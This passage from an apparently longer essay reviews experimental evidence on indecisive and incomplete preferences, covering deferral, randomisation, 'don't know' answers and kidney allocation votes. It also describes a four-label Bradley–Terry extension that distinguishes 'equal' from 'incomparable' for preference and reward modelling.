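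In 2006 Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok showed how choices could distinguish this person from an indifferent one. If someone is indifferent between two options, either can replace the other in any menu. If they are indecisive, adding some third option will show that the two aren't interchangeable. This person would accept either the toss or £30. When we add £40 to the menu, they no longer accept £30 but still accept the toss. Someone indifferent between the toss and £30 would reject both in favour of the £40.

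The test requires a list of every option on a menu that a person would be willing to choose, but most experiments record only one choice, so experimenters have looked for other signs of indecision.

### Paying to put off a choice

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, offered people a choice between a lottery and a sum of cash. People could commit at once to a slightly improved version of either, or keep the two original options open and decide a week later. An indifferent person would prefer the improved lottery to either original, so indifference cannot explain keeping both open. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences were significantly incomplete. But someone with complete preferences might also wait if they expected to learn something, or to feel differently, by the following week. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, raise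 this objection to deferral experiments generally, and add that a taste for randomising could produce the same behaviour.

Later experiments used real goods. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues asked people at the University of St Andrews to choose headsets from 26 menus, which covered every combination of two or more of five models. One group had to pick a headset each time, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". Everyone later made a final choice from one randomly selected menu, and one in four won the headset they had chosen. Winners who had deferred on that menu paid a fee of £1 in the first experiment and £0.50 in the second.

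The analysis covered 128 people in the forced group and 154 in the group that could defer. About a third of those who could defer did so at least once, and they deferred on nearly half of the menus. That is too often to be occasional slips. Indifference doesn't explain it either, because someone who finds the headsets equally good has no reason to risk a fee to avoid picking one. In the first experiment, people could try out the headsets before the final choice, so deferring may have been a way to wait for information. In the second experiment they could not, and deferral was about as common.

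Misunderstanding is harder to rule out as a reason for deferring. In the first experiment, 58 people deferred even when the menu contained only one headset, although deferring could only cost them money. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded them, but report that the main results hold with them included. People may also defer to save effort. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) describes an experiment with a similar fee for deferring choices between lotteries, and acknowledges that people might defer because they have no favourite or because finding one would take too much thought.

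Costa-Gomes and colleagues also tested Luce and Raiffa's 1957 prediction that people forced to choose between incomparable options will often contradict themselves. In the forced group, 57% of people made fully consistent choices, compared with 71% of the group that could defer. However, someone who defers makes fewer choices and has fewer chances to be inconsistent. About 10% of simulated random choosers would have passed the consistency test on the menus where people who could defer did choose, compared with almost none in the forced group. Subtracting those rates shrinks the gap from 14 percentage points to 4.

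A personality questionnaire provides stronger support for the prediction. Among the third of people who scored highest on indecisiveness, 47% were consistent when forced to choose and 78% when they could defer. Among the least indecisive third, the figures were 70% and 72%. The indecisive people who could defer may again have been more consistent because they made fewer choices, but this doesn't explain why indecisive people were less consistent than decisive ones within the forced group.

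### Leaving the choice to chance

Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, gave people a series of choices between a lottery with known odds and a bet with unknown odds, both paying the same two amounts. People could choose either one or let a random device decide. The lottery's odds changed from question to question, so someone who was merely indifferent should have wanted the device at one set of odds at most. About half of the participants used it more than once.

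Some participants may have liked randomising because mixing the two options hedges against the unknown odds. A second experiment therefore charged a small amount for using the randomising device. People who value the hedge should be willing to pay for it, while people who simply cannot choose have no reason to. Among people who had used the device repeatedly, about half behaved as incomplete preferences would predict, and about a third behaved as though they valued randomising. The behaviour of the rest fitted both explanations. Further experiments ruled out mistakes and a failure to notice small changes in the odds. If the proportions carry over, incomparability best explains the behaviour of roughly a quarter of all participants.

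Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva's 2017 experiment supports the rival explanation. People answered each question several times in a row, knowing that it would repeat, and a large majority changed their answer to at least one. Random error is a poor explanation when the same question returns within seconds. Indifference could explain the switching, but not why people were often willing to pay a small amount to have a coin decide. A taste for randomising explains both the switching and the willingness to pay. If one randomly selected answer counts for payment, answering a twice and b once means choosing a with probability two thirds.

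Halevy and colleagues note that switching was more common when the two options were hard to compare, so people may randomise because they cannot rank them. Their own experiment tries to separate this cause from a liking for hedging. People bet on which of two shapes was larger and could mix the two bets in any proportion. For each bet, they also stated the chance of winning that they would accept in exchange, either as a single figure or as a range. Many answers fitted standard expected utility. The others often contradicted even very general models in which people have complete preferences and like to hedge, so the most likely cause is that people could not rank the bets. But everyone wanted to bet on the larger shape, so the difficulty was in judging a fact, not in weighing one value against another.

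### A separate "don't know" answer

Nielsen and Rigotti's method comes closest to something developers could add to a feedback form. They recruited 639 people online to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. People could rank either gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or say they didn't know how to rank them. An algorithm estimated each person's preferences from their rankings and used the estimate to choose a different gamble for them. It ignored every "don't know" answer, so people had a reason to give that answer when a guess might make the estimate less accurate.

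Although 39% of people said "don't know" at least once, they did so in only about 3% of comparisons. They seem to have understood how "don't know" differs from "exactly the same", since almost everyone chose the latter when comparing a gamble with itself. "Don't know" answers also took the longest, which makes inattention an unlikely cause. When the researchers announced the odds, the share of people who said "don't know" at least once stayed the same. So most of the hesitation came from people's attitudes to risk rather than from uncertainty about the odds.

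The same people also compared the gambles without the two extra answers. They violated transitivity far more often in this forced version, and indifference and incompleteness together explained about a third of the violations. At least once, 95% of people preferred one gamble in the free version and the other in the forced version. Nielsen and Rigotti treat these reversals as a sign of hidden incompleteness, but the evidence is weak because mistakes could also produce them. Someone who states 46 clear preferences and has a 6% chance of reversing each one by mistake has a 94% chance of at least one reversal.

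Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that forced choices between gambles this simple probably approximate people's tastes fairly well. That may not be true of long chatbot answers. When the researchers made the gambles more complex and ambiguous, the share of people who said "don't know" at least once rose to 76%. Halevy and colleagues point out that the payment rule does not guarantee honest answers, and that participants who wanted the algorithm to randomise could not teach it to do so.

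### Who should get the kidney?

People may hesitate more over moral questions than over money. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. In the first study, 60 people had to choose a patient in each of 15 cases, while another 62 could also answer that a coin flip should decide. The second group chose the coin flip 30% of the time.

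The table shows the Bradley–Terry score gap that would result from treating the 15 cases as a single vote between the more popular patient and the less popular one.

| Votes counted | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced group | 751 | 149 | 1.62 |
| Other group, coin flips dropped | 581 | 74 | 2.06 |
| Other group, half a vote each per coin flip | 718.5 | 211.5 | 1.22 |

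Neither way of handling the coin flips reproduces the forced vote, and McElfresh and colleagues reject both statistically. If the two groups were otherwise alike, and people with a clear preference voted the same way in both, we estimate that undecided people would have chosen the more popular patient about 71% of the time when forced, so forcing them to answer did more than add random votes.

In one comparison, two patients who needed a kidney were identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other had four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most people who could leave it to a coin did so. If people had been indifferent, the forced vote would have been close to even. They may have noticed the extra drink but thought it too trivial to decide who gets a kidney. Some may also have thought a coin fairer, or wanted to avoid responsibility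 for the decision. Someone who can rank the patients may therefore still choose the coin because of a moral view about how to decide.

In a second study, two groups of 132 people each judged 40 random pairs of patients, and again only one group could answer with a coin flip. McElfresh and colleagues then compared several models of when people do so. In the simplest, each person has a single utility scale and tends to flip a coin when the gap d between two patients is small. The chance of a coin flip is

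exp(λ) / (exp(d) + exp(−d) + exp(λ)),

where λ is the person's threshold for choosing. With λ = 1, the chance is 58% when the patients are equal and 27% when the gap is 2.

The table covers the 106 people who used the coin at least once. For each model, it shows how many of them that model predicted best on answers held back from fitting, and the model's median log loss, where lower is better.

| Coin flips are more likely when | Best model for | Log loss |
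|---|---|---|
| the utility gap is small | 29 people | 0.85 |
| both patients have high utility | 22 | 0.83 |
| the utility gap is large | 11 | 0.90 |
| both patients have low utility | 8 | 0.88 |
| neither patient leads on every feature | 0 | 0.95 |
| (standard logit model) | 5 | 0.90 |
| (random answers) | 1 | 1.10 |
| (neural network) | 30 | 1.15 |

The model closest to incomparability, in which people choose only if one patient leads on every feature, did not fit anyone's answers best. A single scale with a threshold did much better, which supports the sceptical view that "neither" often means "too close to call". But the incomparability model is crude because it uses only a patient's weakest feature. It would predict a coin flip between two patients even if one was 40 years younger and the other had one drink fewer. The differences in log loss are also small, and each fit used only 20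 answers.

Forced answers showed even less about why people hesitated. In the group without a coin, the small-gap and large-gap models both had a log loss of 0.47, although they give opposite predictions of when people are undecided.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether people give the same answer when a moral question is repeated. Participants answered 60 questions about which patient should receive a kidney in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The main study repeated six of the questions twice per session, varying the order of the patients and their features, and analysed answers from 52 people. People gave their own usual answer more than 99% of the time on three easy questions and 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial ones.

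These data allow a rough version of the variance split described earlier, because many people answered the same question many times. In one case, the first patient would gain 10 years of life and had an elderly dependent. The second would gain 20 years and had no dependents. The vote was 53 to 47, so the total variance was 0.249. If a person gives their usual answer with probability s, their own variance is s(1 − s). Across participants, s had a mean of 0.864 and a standard deviation of 0.144, so the average within-person variance was

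0.864 − 0.864² − 0.144² ≈ 0.097.

About 39% of the variance was therefore within people and 61% between them. The within-person share is smaller than the rough estimate from ten ChatGPT users. Participants may have remembered some of their earlier answers, which would make their preferences look more stable than they are. The between-person share may also include people who were torn but settled on an arbitrary answer and kept giving it.

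People took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones, so haste doesn't explain the changes. Participants could go back before confirming an answer but did so in fewer than 2% of trials on the repeated questions, so misclicks were probably rare. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers and found more changes when the two patients' scores were close. Noise around a single utility would produce this pattern, but so would indifference or being torn, and participants could not decline to choose.

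### Adding "equal" and "incomparable" to Bradley–Terry

The threshold model above has one "undecided" answer and one scale. Drago and colleagues instead give each option a separate utility for each of d objectives, and let annotators choose among four labels. Let δₖ be option a's lead over b on objective k. The four scores are

- a is better: ½ Σ δₖ
- b is better: −½ Σ δₖ
- equal: α
- incomparable: γS + β, where S = √(Σ (δₖ − δ̄)²) and δ̄ is the mean lead.

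The probability of each label is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of all four exponentials. S is large when a leads strongly on one objective and trails on another. The parameters α and β set how readily the annotator uses the last two labels, and γ sets how sensitive the annotator is to conflict. With one objective and no "incomparable" label, the model reduces to a 1970 version of Bradley–Terry that allows ties. Removing "equal" as well gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula.

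In the example of the legal and musical careers, the two objectives are income and artistry. If law leads by 4 on income and trails by 3 on artistry, its mean lead is 0.5 and S = √(3.5² + 3.5²) = 4.95. With α = ½, β = 0 and γ = ½, the scores are 0.5 for law, −0.5 for the clarinet, 0.5 for equal and 2.47 for incomparable. Their exponentials are 1.65, 0.61, 1.65 and 11.88, which add up to 15.79. Dividing each exponential by this total gives the first row below. The second row shows what happens if law leads by 0.5 on both objectives.

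| Law's lead on income and artistry | Law | Clarinet | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and −3 | 10.4% | 3.8% | 10.4% | 75.3% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 33.6% | 12.4% | 33.6% | 20.4% |

If developers keep only the clear choices, law wins 73% of them in both rows, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit gives both rows the same gap of 1. The four-label model preserves the difference between the rows. It also reflects the small-improvement argument, because "incomparable" is still the most likely answer, at 77%, when law's lead on income rises from 4 to 4.5.

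Drago and colleagues require any such model to behave sensibly in extreme cases. When one option is far better on every objective, the most likely label must be a clear preference. When the options match on every objective, it must be "equal", and when each option is far better on at least one objective, it must be "incomparable". They prove that with two or more objectives, no model meeting these requirements has a loss that is convex in the utility differences for every label.

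The loss in this example is not convex, because it is higher at the midpoint between two points than at either of them. When the leads are 4 and −4, the model gives "incomparable" a probability of 82%, so the loss for that label is 0.20. The loss is the same when the leads are −4 and 4. Halfway between these points, both leads are zero and the probability falls to 22%, so the loss rises to 1.54.

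Without convexity, training can settle on a solution that is only locally best. The bound on the resulting error includes a term that grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and does not shrink with more data. For two objectives, Drago and colleagues give a method that finds the best overall fit when utilities are weighted sums of known features. The practical effect of losing convexity is less clear for a large reward model, because training a neural network is not a convex problem even with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

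Developers must also know the number of objectives in advance. That may be reasonable for a self-driving car that trades speed against safety, but it is harder for a chatbot answer, which people could judge in dozens of ways. Even with the right number, unlimited data only partly determine the separate utilities. With two objectives, the data cannot determine which utility belongs to which objective or how strongly the two conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of utilities fit the data equally well. The sum of the utilities across objectives is always identifiable. Drago and colleagues illustrate the model in a simulated grid world and do not test it on human answers.

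The model treats "incomparable" as a sign of conflict between objectives, and Drago and colleagues set aside confusion and missing information. The parameter β could account for a constant rate of confusion. But if annotators are confused more often when answers differ in many ways, the fitted model may count their confusion as conflict. The coin-flip answers in the kidney study would cause a similar problem, because most people declined to choose even between two patients who differed only by one drink a week, which involves no conflict between objectives.
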